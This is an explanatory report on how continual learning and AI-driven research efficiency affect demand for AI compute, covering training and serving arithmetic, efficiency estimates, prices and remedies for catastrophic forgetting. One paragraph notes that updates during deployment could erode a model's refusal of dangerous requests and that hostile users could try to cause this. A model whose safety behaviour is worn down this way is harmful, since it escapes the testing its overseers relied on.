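# How continual learning and AI-driven research affect the demand for computing power

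## What AI compute is spent on, and two developments that could change it

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. Engineers measure it in operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or in chip-hours, each of which is one chip working for one hour. AI companies use compute to build models and run them for users. Two developments could change how much of it the world needs. One is continual learning, in which an AI system keeps gaining knowledge or skill after its release. The other is using AI to find ways to train and run AI with less compute. Both can reduce the compute needed for a given result, but they can also give chips new work or make AI worth using more.

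### Weights, tokens, training and inference

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical structure of connected nodes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a network's weights as the parameters that represent the strength of its connections. Small models have a few billion weights and large ones a trillion or more.

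Language models process and generate text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates 100 tokens to about 75 English words. Some models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem, which the user does not see but OpenAI bills as output. A two-line answer can therefore require thousands of tokens.

Training sets the model's weights, which start as random numbers. The training program runs text through the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In later stages, the model attempts problems, and the program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the good ones more likely. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Engineers also call it serving when the output is for customers.

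A simple rule estimates the compute needed to train and run a model. Passing one token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 operations. Training also works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error, which brings the total to about 6 operations per weight for each token. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × weights × training tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies this rule to a list of open models, including Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights and 36 trillion training tokens, for which it gives 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At 2 operations per weight, the same amount of arithmetic would process about 108 trillion tokens in use, three times the length of the training text. Whether a model ever processes that many depends on how widely it is used.

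Training on practice takes more computation per token than training on plain text. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), which compares two training methods of this kind, counts 2 operations per weight to write a practice token, 2 to recompute its probability and 6 to update the model. Writing an answer and learning from it therefore takes about five times as much arithmetic as writing it alone.

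Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, so the rule has to be adjusted to count only those weights. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each token. The rule also leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

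The context is the text a model can read while answering: instructions, documents, the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. The model loses this text when the session ends.

When a prompt arrives, the chips process all its tokens together. They use each weight they fetch from memory for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the speed of arithmetic sets the limit. When the model generates a response, each new token depends on the one before, so the chips have to go through the weights again at every step. For a single user, they do very little arithmetic with each weight they fetch, so the speed of memory sets the limit and much of their arithmetic capacity sits unused.

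Without some form of storage, the model would also have to reprocess the whole text at every step. The KV cache avoids this by storing intermediate results, called "keys" and "values", but it takes up memory. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta. The model's weights take up 26 gigabytes and the cache for one text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7, so the caches for four such texts need more memory than the weights. Later designs shrank the cache considerably.

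Operators can use the idle arithmetic capacity by serving many requests together. Each pass through the weights then yields one token for every request, and the number of requests that one copy of the model serves at the same time is the batch size. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, models this for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. By its formulas, a batch of 100 requests takes about 0.92 seconds and yields 100,000 answer tokens, while a batch of 870 takes about 1.3 seconds and yields 870,000. Chip time per written token falls by a factor of six, though the number of operations per token stays the same. Past about 870 requests, arithmetic becomes the limit and larger batches stop helping. Real racks are slower than the formulas predict. When Epoch AI fitted the formulas to measured runs, its estimate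 for a well-filled rack dropped from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

Long contexts reduce the gain because each request needs its own KV cache. Epoch AI estimated that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, a fortyfold drop for prompts sixteen times as long. "Compute per token" is therefore an average that depends on how much text the model reads, how much it writes and which other requests share the chips.

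Prices follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices as $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written and $0.20 per million read from cache. These include whatever margin Anthropic earns, but writing costs five times as much as reading, which is about what one would expect from how models process tokens.

### An identity for total compute

All of this fits into one line:

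total compute = research and training compute + (tasks × tokens per task × compute per token)

The first term covers the training of released models, any updates to them, and experimental compute, which is used for research runs that do not themselves produce a released model. It also includes inference that a laboratory runs for its own research, including the practice answers a model writes during training, so that this inference is not counted again under serving. The bracket covers serving, which means running models on users' tasks. A task is a piece of work that a user hands over, from a single question to a week of programming.

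The identity is useful because people often mistake growth in one quantity for growth in another, but it is true by definition and so can't be used to make predictions. Tokens, chip-hours, dollars and effective compute are especially easy to confuse. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method halves the training compute needed to reach that level, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

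A hypothetical company sells one product. Over a year, its customers' token use grows tenfold, and better software cuts the compute per token to a third of what it was. The price of renting a chip falls from $3 to $2 an hour. The company also trains its next model with a method that is twice as efficient, using fewer chip-hours than it did for the last one.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
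| Tokens served | 10 billion | 100 billion | 10 times |
| Tokens served per chip-hour | 10 million | 30 million | 3 times |
| Chip-hours for serving | 1,000 | 3,333 | 3.3 times |
| Dollars for serving | 3,000 | 6,667 | 2.2 times |
| Chip-hours for training | 1,000 | 800 | down 20% |
| Effective compute for training, in year-one chip-hours | 1,000 | 1,600 | up 60% |

The company needs more than three times as many chips as before to serve its customers, even after the threefold saving. Its serving bill has more than doubled, although its cost per token has dropped by 78 per cent. Training now uses less physical compute but more effective compute.

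Published figures diverge in the same way. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens processed by Google and by the industry as a whole was growing around tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. One likely reason for the gap is that smaller models, which need less compute per token, took over work that had needed larger ones. Token growth would therefore have been a poor forecast of chip sales. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year.

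### Continual learning and its forms

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from experience after release. This excludes extra effort on a single question. A system that tries ten answers and keeps the best one is unchanged afterwards, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning in Transition*. Older research looked almost entirely at changes to the model's weights, but their survey also includes memory, stored skills and working rules kept outside the model. The wider definition is better for studying compute because these forms of learning use compute in different ways.

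A full weight update trains the whole model further on new material. This takes as much compute as any other training on the same amount of material, but afterwards the model has no extra text to process.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers add to a shared model to specialise it without changing the original weights. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, compares LoRA to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

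Stored notes need no training. The system writes what it has learned to a file or database and puts some of it back into the context when a later task needs it. In many such systems, the notes form one growing file. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes how this makes models process more and more text for every query, and proposes fetching only the related notes.

Long context is the simplest form of continual learning. The system keeps the model's earlier work in its input, which can be very long. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, could take about 2 million tokens. This is a borderline case of continual learning because the model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless someone carries the text into the next one.

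AI systems can adapt through context, weights or both. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), a study of such agents, suggests that training can help an agent make better use of the experience it has kept.

### Why most released models keep their weights fixed

Developers update their products in steps. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and release it. Between releases, nothing a user types changes the weights. When a chatbot recalls a customer's name, it has looked the name up. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) finds that current memory systems for agents also adapt almost exclusively through outside memory and context, while the core model stays the same.

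The best-known obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. One set of weights holds everything the model can do, so an adjustment that helps with a new task can make the model worse at old ones. Hou and colleagues cite work on models of 1 to 7 billion weights in which forgetting increased with model size. They also cite a finding that part of the apparent loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge and has only become worse at applying it to the task.

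A model can forget what it has learned even when its weights don't change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested several methods of teaching Qwen3-8B three unrelated subjects in a row (using software tools, company finances, biology). GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, gained almost 40 per cent on finance and then lost nearly all of that gain during biology. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting level, and it retrains every weight while pulling the model towards its own earlier behaviour. The test used one small model and 500 training examples per subject, so it is weak evidence about the largest systems, but it does count against the idea that relying on notes and prompts is safer than changing the weights.

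Cost is another obstacle. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* says full retraining is too expensive for frequent updates. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which stores an agent's skills outside the model, says cost and complexity are why most agents run on fixed weights.

Continual learning also complicates safety testing. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A safety test is informative because customers get the same model that the testers examined. What a model learns about refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so updates from live use could erode it, and hostile users could try to cause this deliberately.

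Researchers are working on the problem. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that adjusts its own weights. Fan's team tested the model by giving it a damaged version of itself to repair, which is quite different from learning a customer's business.

### AI-driven research efficiency

AI-driven research efficiency means using AI to find ways to train or run AI with less computing power. People have been making such improvements for years, but AI systems now do some of the searching. Anthropic, for instance, markets Fable 5.2 for research loops in which the model changes something, measures the result and tries again.

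*Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research, includes a task of this kind. An AI system must redesign the training of a very small language model, of at most 50.3 million weights, so that it uses as few operations per token as possible. The model's prediction error must stay below a set threshold and its memory use below 44 gigabytes, and its training text must come from a fixed pool. The score depends on the number of operations, not on how fast the program runs. This allows a clean comparison, but a design with fewer operations can still occupy the chips for just as long if it uses them inefficiently, so a reduction in operations may not reduce chip-hours by the same proportion.

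### Where each development enters the identity

Both developments touch every term, and nearly always in both directions.

| Term | Continual learning | AI-driven research efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | Lower: updates replace some retraining from scratch. Raise: each update is itself training, possibly one for every customer. | Lower: a given ability takes less compute to train. Raise: AI researchers need chips to run on and chips for their experiments. |
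| Tasks | Lower: fewer repeat requests after a failure. Raise: a system that has learned a job is worth giving more work. | Lower: no obvious route. Raise: cheaper and better AI attracts more use. |
| Tokens per task | Lower: less explaining and fewer false starts. Raise: notes and long contexts are extra text to read. | Lower: methods that reach an answer with less reasoning. Raise: cheap tokens make longer reasoning affordable. |
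| Compute per token | Lower: a small model with experience may replace a large one without. Raise: separate weights for each customer split up batches, and long contexts enlarge the KV cache. | Lower: better serving software and smaller models of equal ability. Raise: savings may go into running larger models. |

The entries also affect one another. A company that trains its notes into the weights increases the first term to reduce tokens per task. If it does so separately for each customer, compute per token may also rise, because requests that need different weights are harder to serve in one batch.

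## How fast AI was already getting cheaper

People were making AI cheaper to train and run long before AI systems could help much with the work. AI-driven research has to beat that earlier pace before we can credit it with changing compute demand. Published estimates of the pace vary widely, from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year for training alone, largely because they measure different things.

### How researchers infer efficiency

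Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing models. The simplest method is to choose a level of ability and track how much compute is needed to reach it over time. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this using the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, newer networks could match that accuracy with 44 times less training compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the result may depend on which test defines the level of ability.

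Two language models rarely perform at exactly the same level, so many estimates use a statistical version of the method. Suppose that tenfold more training compute raises a test score by 10 points when nothing else changes. A year later, a laboratory trains a new model with the same amount of compute and scores 5 points higher. Gaining those 5 points from compute alone would have taken 10^(5/10), or about 3.2, times as much compute, so the efficiency gain is about 3.2-fold.

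The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If tenfold more compute added 20 points, the same 5-point improvement would imply only a 1.8-fold gain. The unexplained part also includes everything researchers failed to measure, as well as errors in their guesses about how much compute each company used.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024 by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They compared 231 models by size, date and error in predicting text. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. But they attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in models to more compute and data.

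Compute and methods improved together in those years, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho's team also assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that labs with large budgets also tend to have more efficient methods, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

### Gains that grow with scale

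The 2024 estimate is that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its modern parts for older ones. Most of the modern parts had cut the compute needed by less than half. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the type of network that came before the Transformer, but all the changes combined gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

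That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. The gap grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team estimated that the gap was about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017.

For each type of network, the error above an unavoidable minimum falls as a power of compute, k / Cᵃ, where C is the amount of compute. If the Transformer has a larger exponent, b, than the network it replaces, the compute saving from switching is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − a/b, which grows with C. With invented exponents of 0.06 and 0.10, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the saving by about 2.5 without any further discovery.

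Another gain that grew with scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. An influential early rule gave large models too little text. This wasted little compute in small training runs but more in large ones. A new rule, which researchers call Chinchilla scaling, replaced it in 2022.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain by extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 per cent of the total, counted in doublings. The extrapolation is very long, from experiments of at most about 10¹⁸ operations to training runs of 10²³.

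If the result holds, some of the apparent gain from better methods came from using more compute. The compute used to train notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year at the time, and a developer that kept its training runs the same size would have gained much less efficiency. Forecasters therefore can't simply assume the historical efficiency rate will continue and subtract it from compute demand, because part of the efficiency gain would stop if training runs stopped growing.

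Measured gains are indeed lower at a small, fixed scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of about 124 million weights to a set error as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Compared with the 2019 model GPT-2, the records imply a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with the training text held constant. Almost all the time saved during the contest came from needing fewer operations. Using the chips better added only about 1.1-fold, probably because the contest started from software that was already well tuned.

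### How much comes from better data

The speedrun leaves out improvements in training text, which may account for more of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. They compared the models on fairly easy question-answering tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the newer recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

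Patel and Han warn that this doesn't prove work on model design hardly mattered. Much of that work made large training runs possible by stopping them from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that small experiments can't show. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer material too.

### A tenfold estimate and its critics

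Ho now thinks progress is faster than he estimated in 2024. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he estimates around 10-fold progress a year, with an 80 per cent credible interval of 2- to 50-fold. This covers all of training, including the later stages, known as post-training. He made this judgement after reviewing earlier estimates, none of which fully captures post-training.

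The data behind those estimates can be very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or 244 million-fold. In another, less extreme example from Ho, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which works out to a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

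Ho finds his own estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain per year hard to reconcile with the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's training would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho thinks better data and gains that depend on scale explain much of the discrepancy, though he isn't sure they are enough to account for it.

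Byrnes (2026) is more sceptical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He says he has never trained a language model, and he draws heavily on Gundlach's experiments. He estimates that improvements to the core training method since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the tuning that goes with it, add up to less than a tenfold gain, or roughly 30 per cent a year. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data or to engineering that makes fuller use of chips.

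Engineering of that kind has a ceiling, since no company can use more than 100 per cent of its chips' capacity, and its gains are easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, has trouble connecting them, and drops to 40 per cent until its engineers restore it to 60. Someone might record the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency and also count the new chips in full, but the company has gained only the chips, because it uses the same share of its capacity as before.

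Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2. Nanochat cost $73 to train in early 2026, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. He roughly attributes 6-fold to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to better training methods, 2.5-fold to better use of the chips and 8-fold to better data. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiments. Because the breakdown is a guess, the match is only weak evidence for that rate, but about twofold a year does seem reasonable for small models without post-training. Explaining the larger estimates requires growing scale, post-training or learning from other models.

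### Why old abilities get cheap so quickly

Progress in matching an ability that some model already has is called catch-up progress, and it is faster than progress at the frontier. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. For each score level, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The required compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to some levels, based on Scher's judgement. Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

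A commenter on Scher's post objected that models such as Grok 3 and Llama distort the result, because their makers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model of equal ability would then look like a breakthrough. This can't be the whole explanation, because several score levels without these models still show falls of 16- to 26-fold.

A bigger reason is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it can't save compute this way. Later developers can also choose training text to suit well-known tests, which makes some of the measured progress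 less useful than it looks.

Strong models have quickly become available on ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures.

Catch-up and frontier progress affect different terms of the compute-demand identity. Catch-up moves existing abilities into smaller models, which lowers the compute per token for tasks AI can already do. Frontier progress determines how much a laboratory gets from the compute it uses for its next leading model, so a 16-fold rate of catch-up doesn't give that laboratory 16 times as much effective compute.

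| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core training methods since 2018, apart from the Transformer | About 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach | One small model with the text held constant, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and text for small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Training on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
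| Scher | Matching existing abilities, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

### What has happened to prices

The cost of using AI has fallen quickly too, but most of the evidence is about prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole tests by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. Their price records run from April 2024 to autumn 2025. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they had 138 prices for 93 models.

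They then fitted an equation in which the logarithm of the price depends on the score and the date. The coefficient on the date gives the yearly change in price for a constant score. In their main analysis they kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these, prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year on the science questions and on a set of competition mathematics problems. With all models included, prices fell roughly half as fast. They had only 21 prices for a software engineering test, too few to rule out the possibility that prices had not fallen.

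An earlier study by Cottier and colleagues found that token prices fell much faster, 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Part of the difference is that reasoning models can cost less per token but more per question, because they generate many more tokens. The cost of running the whole test includes those extra tokens.

The rate also depends on the models' level of ability. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest scores on the science questions, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. An average fall in the price of AI therefore depends heavily on which abilities it includes.

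In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI gave a higher estimate, reporting that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, faster than that of any other transformative technology. *The price of AI is crashing* (Martindale, 2026) lists computing, DNA sequencing and lithium batteries among the technologies whose prices fell more slowly.

Prices can fall faster than the amount of compute a task needs, so none of these figures measures how quickly AI's need for compute is falling. Competition can reduce the seller's profit, a company may sell at a loss to win customers, and chips get cheaper. Suppose a task takes 2 chip-hours at $3 each and the provider charges $12 for it. A year later it takes 1.5 chip-hours at $2 each, and a new rival has pushed the price down to $4. The price has fallen by two thirds and the provider's cost by half, but the chip time has fallen by only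 a quarter.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. They used open models because anyone with suitable chips can serve one, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of running it. They divided the yearly fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about 3-fold a year from better methods. Byrnes finds this figure believable and thinks distillation is the main cause, which would make the figure a catch-up rate as well.

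The average cost of running a test on new models in the dataset stayed level or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Although a given level of ability was getting much cheaper, the newest abilities cost as much as ever.

### What the laboratories' own measurements add

Outsiders usually have to guess how a company's training is going, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the prediction error from the first stage of training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over text the model had not seen before. A lower loss means better predictions.

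According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses OpenAI's tests of 13 models on text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

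Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so this is not necessarily a sevenfold acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. Separating the two effects requires knowing each model's training compute. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that when it succeeded, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing capacity took effect together. This explanation seems at least as likely as a sudden change in the pace of research, with or without help from AI.

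The measurements may also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI's admission that the test text is a small sample.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart in the slow period before 2026, had similar losses. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability. For scale, GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, the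 part of post-training in which a model practises on problems.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning.

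*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress a measure based only on pretraining leaves out. Among open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-model frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). The leading laboratories' closed models may behave differently. If they are similar, a baseline that uses only pretraining data would miss about half of ordinary progress, and a forecaster could easily mistake that half for the effect of AI-driven research.

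## Continual learning and the cost of training

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency mostly compare models that developers trained from scratch. Continual learning could make some of that training unnecessary. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues observed in *Continual Learning* (2023) that when new data arrive, companies commonly train a new model on the old and new data together. The new data are usually a small part of the total, so most of the work repeats earlier training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 15 trillion tokens. Training it further on 6 billion tokens of newer text takes about 1/2,500 as much arithmetic as the original training. The saving is useful only if the model keeps its old abilities, and it could disappear if companies respond by training all the time.

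### Why new training damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting happens because each training step reduces the error only on the text the model is currently processing. Other subjects depend on the same weights, so a step that improves a medical answer can spoil a legal one without the measured error reflecting it. This does little harm in the original training run, because legal text soon comes up again and corrects the damage. If an update contains only medical text, nothing corrects the damage, and it builds up over thousands of steps.

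*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) reports that a Mistral model's accuracy on an old coding task fell from 100 per cent to 5 per cent after ordinary training on a new one. When the researchers mixed old examples into the training, accuracy on the old task stayed at 98 per cent and the model learned the new task slightly better. On a separate, stricter test, the same method kept only 74 per cent.

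Learning even a single new fact can make a model forget others. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. When they trained each fact as a repeated statement, the model could answer only 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts at the end. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46 per cent. Whether the model retained a fact depended on how they taught the later facts, not on how they had taught that fact. Learning this way takes more computing power than the length of the new material suggests, because another model had to write the examples.

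Forgetting also depends on how full the model is. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. They trained a model of 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, which nearly filled it, and found that it could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. Models with spare capacity could learn with little forgetting. To reduce serving costs, developers often train small models on very large amounts of text, so the cheapest models to run may be the hardest to update. Leaving room for later learning could mean serving a larger model, which uses more compute per token.

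### Remedies and their cost

The most reliable remedy is replay, which means mixing old material into the new. Damage to old abilities then shows up as error during the update, and training corrects it. Replay uses compute in proportion to its share of the text. If half the tokens are old, learning each new token takes twice as much compute. Storing the old data costs very little. Verwimp and colleagues cite a calculation for ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, in which storage costs 66 cents a month and training a model once costs $500.

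More replay generally makes learning more stable. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that replay is sometimes a better use of compute than a larger model. It tested models on a sequence of languages with 100 billion tokens each.

A developer without the original training text can use the model to generate replacement text. Marek and colleagues did this with a model of 2 million weights that learned four simple tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Before each new task, they saved a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Ordinary training wiped out the old skills, but training that included these examples preserved them all. Generating an example adds about a third to the arithmetic needed to train on it, and more than a third to the chip time.

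Researchers can also limit how far the weights move. The simplest way is to take smaller steps, but Marek and colleagues found that the number of steps rises in inverse proportion, so steps a tenth as large take about ten times as much compute. Replay let them take large steps without much forgetting, so needing fewer steps can offset some of the compute that replay uses.

A more selective method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates which weights matter most for old material and resists changes to them. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) compared it with replay by updating a model of 3 billion weights month by month on web text from 2013 to 2024. It measured how much worse the updated model predicted text from earlier months than a model trained on all the months at once. The extra loss was 0.082 with no remedy, 0.055 with elastic weight consolidation, and 0.007 with replay.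 Elastic weight consolidation also needs extra memory and running time. *MSSR* (2026) cites the difficulty of estimating the importance of billions of weights as one reason to prefer replay.

Adapters leave the original weights alone, so an operator can remove one and get the old model back. They save less compute than their size suggests, because the chips still have to pass every token forwards and backwards through the whole model to work out how to change the small set of added weights. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026), LoRA needed less memory than full updates but took about as long. Adapters don't reliably prevent forgetting either. In one of Marek's tests, LoRA learned less than full training and forgot more. O'Neill and colleagues made successive adapters change the model in different directions to keep them from interfering with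 one another, but the model remembered the earlier facts no better.

Another approach is to train the model on its own answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as teacher and student. The student answers a question unaided, while the teacher is also given an expert's example. Training then moves the student's word choices towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on answers it would already give, its weights need to change less. The model learned three skills in a row (science questions, tool use and medical reasoning) without losing the earlier ones, whereas a model trained in the ordinary way on the experts' examples lost them. The method takes more computation because the student must write an answer and the teacher must process it, which adds about 4 operations per weight to the usual 6 for each token.

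All these methods deal with forgetting, but a network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) taught an image-recognition network five new kinds of object at a time. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same objects, but by the time it had 100 kinds to recognise, its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Many of its units, the nodes of the network, had stopped responding to almost anything. The team fixed this with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values at each step. This removed the loss of plasticity entirely and should add little arithmetic, because it only requires tracking how much each unit is used. The experiments used image networks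 and simulated robots, so they don't show how much large language models would benefit.

### Updating compared with retraining

Older research on continual learning contains little about computing cost. Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 papers from major conferences in 2022 and 2023, and more than half never mentioned it. Most of the field was trying to save storage, which cost less than computing.

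*TiC-LM* has one of the clearest comparisons of continual updating and retraining for language models. Li and colleagues trained seven models from scratch, each on all the web text available by its cutoff date, with the cutoffs roughly two years apart. Together these models used 1.16 trillion tokens. The continually updated model used 440 billion, which reduced compute by a factor of 2.6, even though half the text in each update was replayed from earlier data. It predicted old text about as well as the retrained models and new text better, partly because it was updated every month.

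The updated model did not match retraining on every measure. It was worse at predicting the documentation of NumPy, a long-established programming library, and scored 49.3 on a set of general tests, against 50.6 for the last retrained model. Replaying old text also slowed its learning of subjects that change quickly. For PyTorch, a newer library, it did better when trained without the old text.

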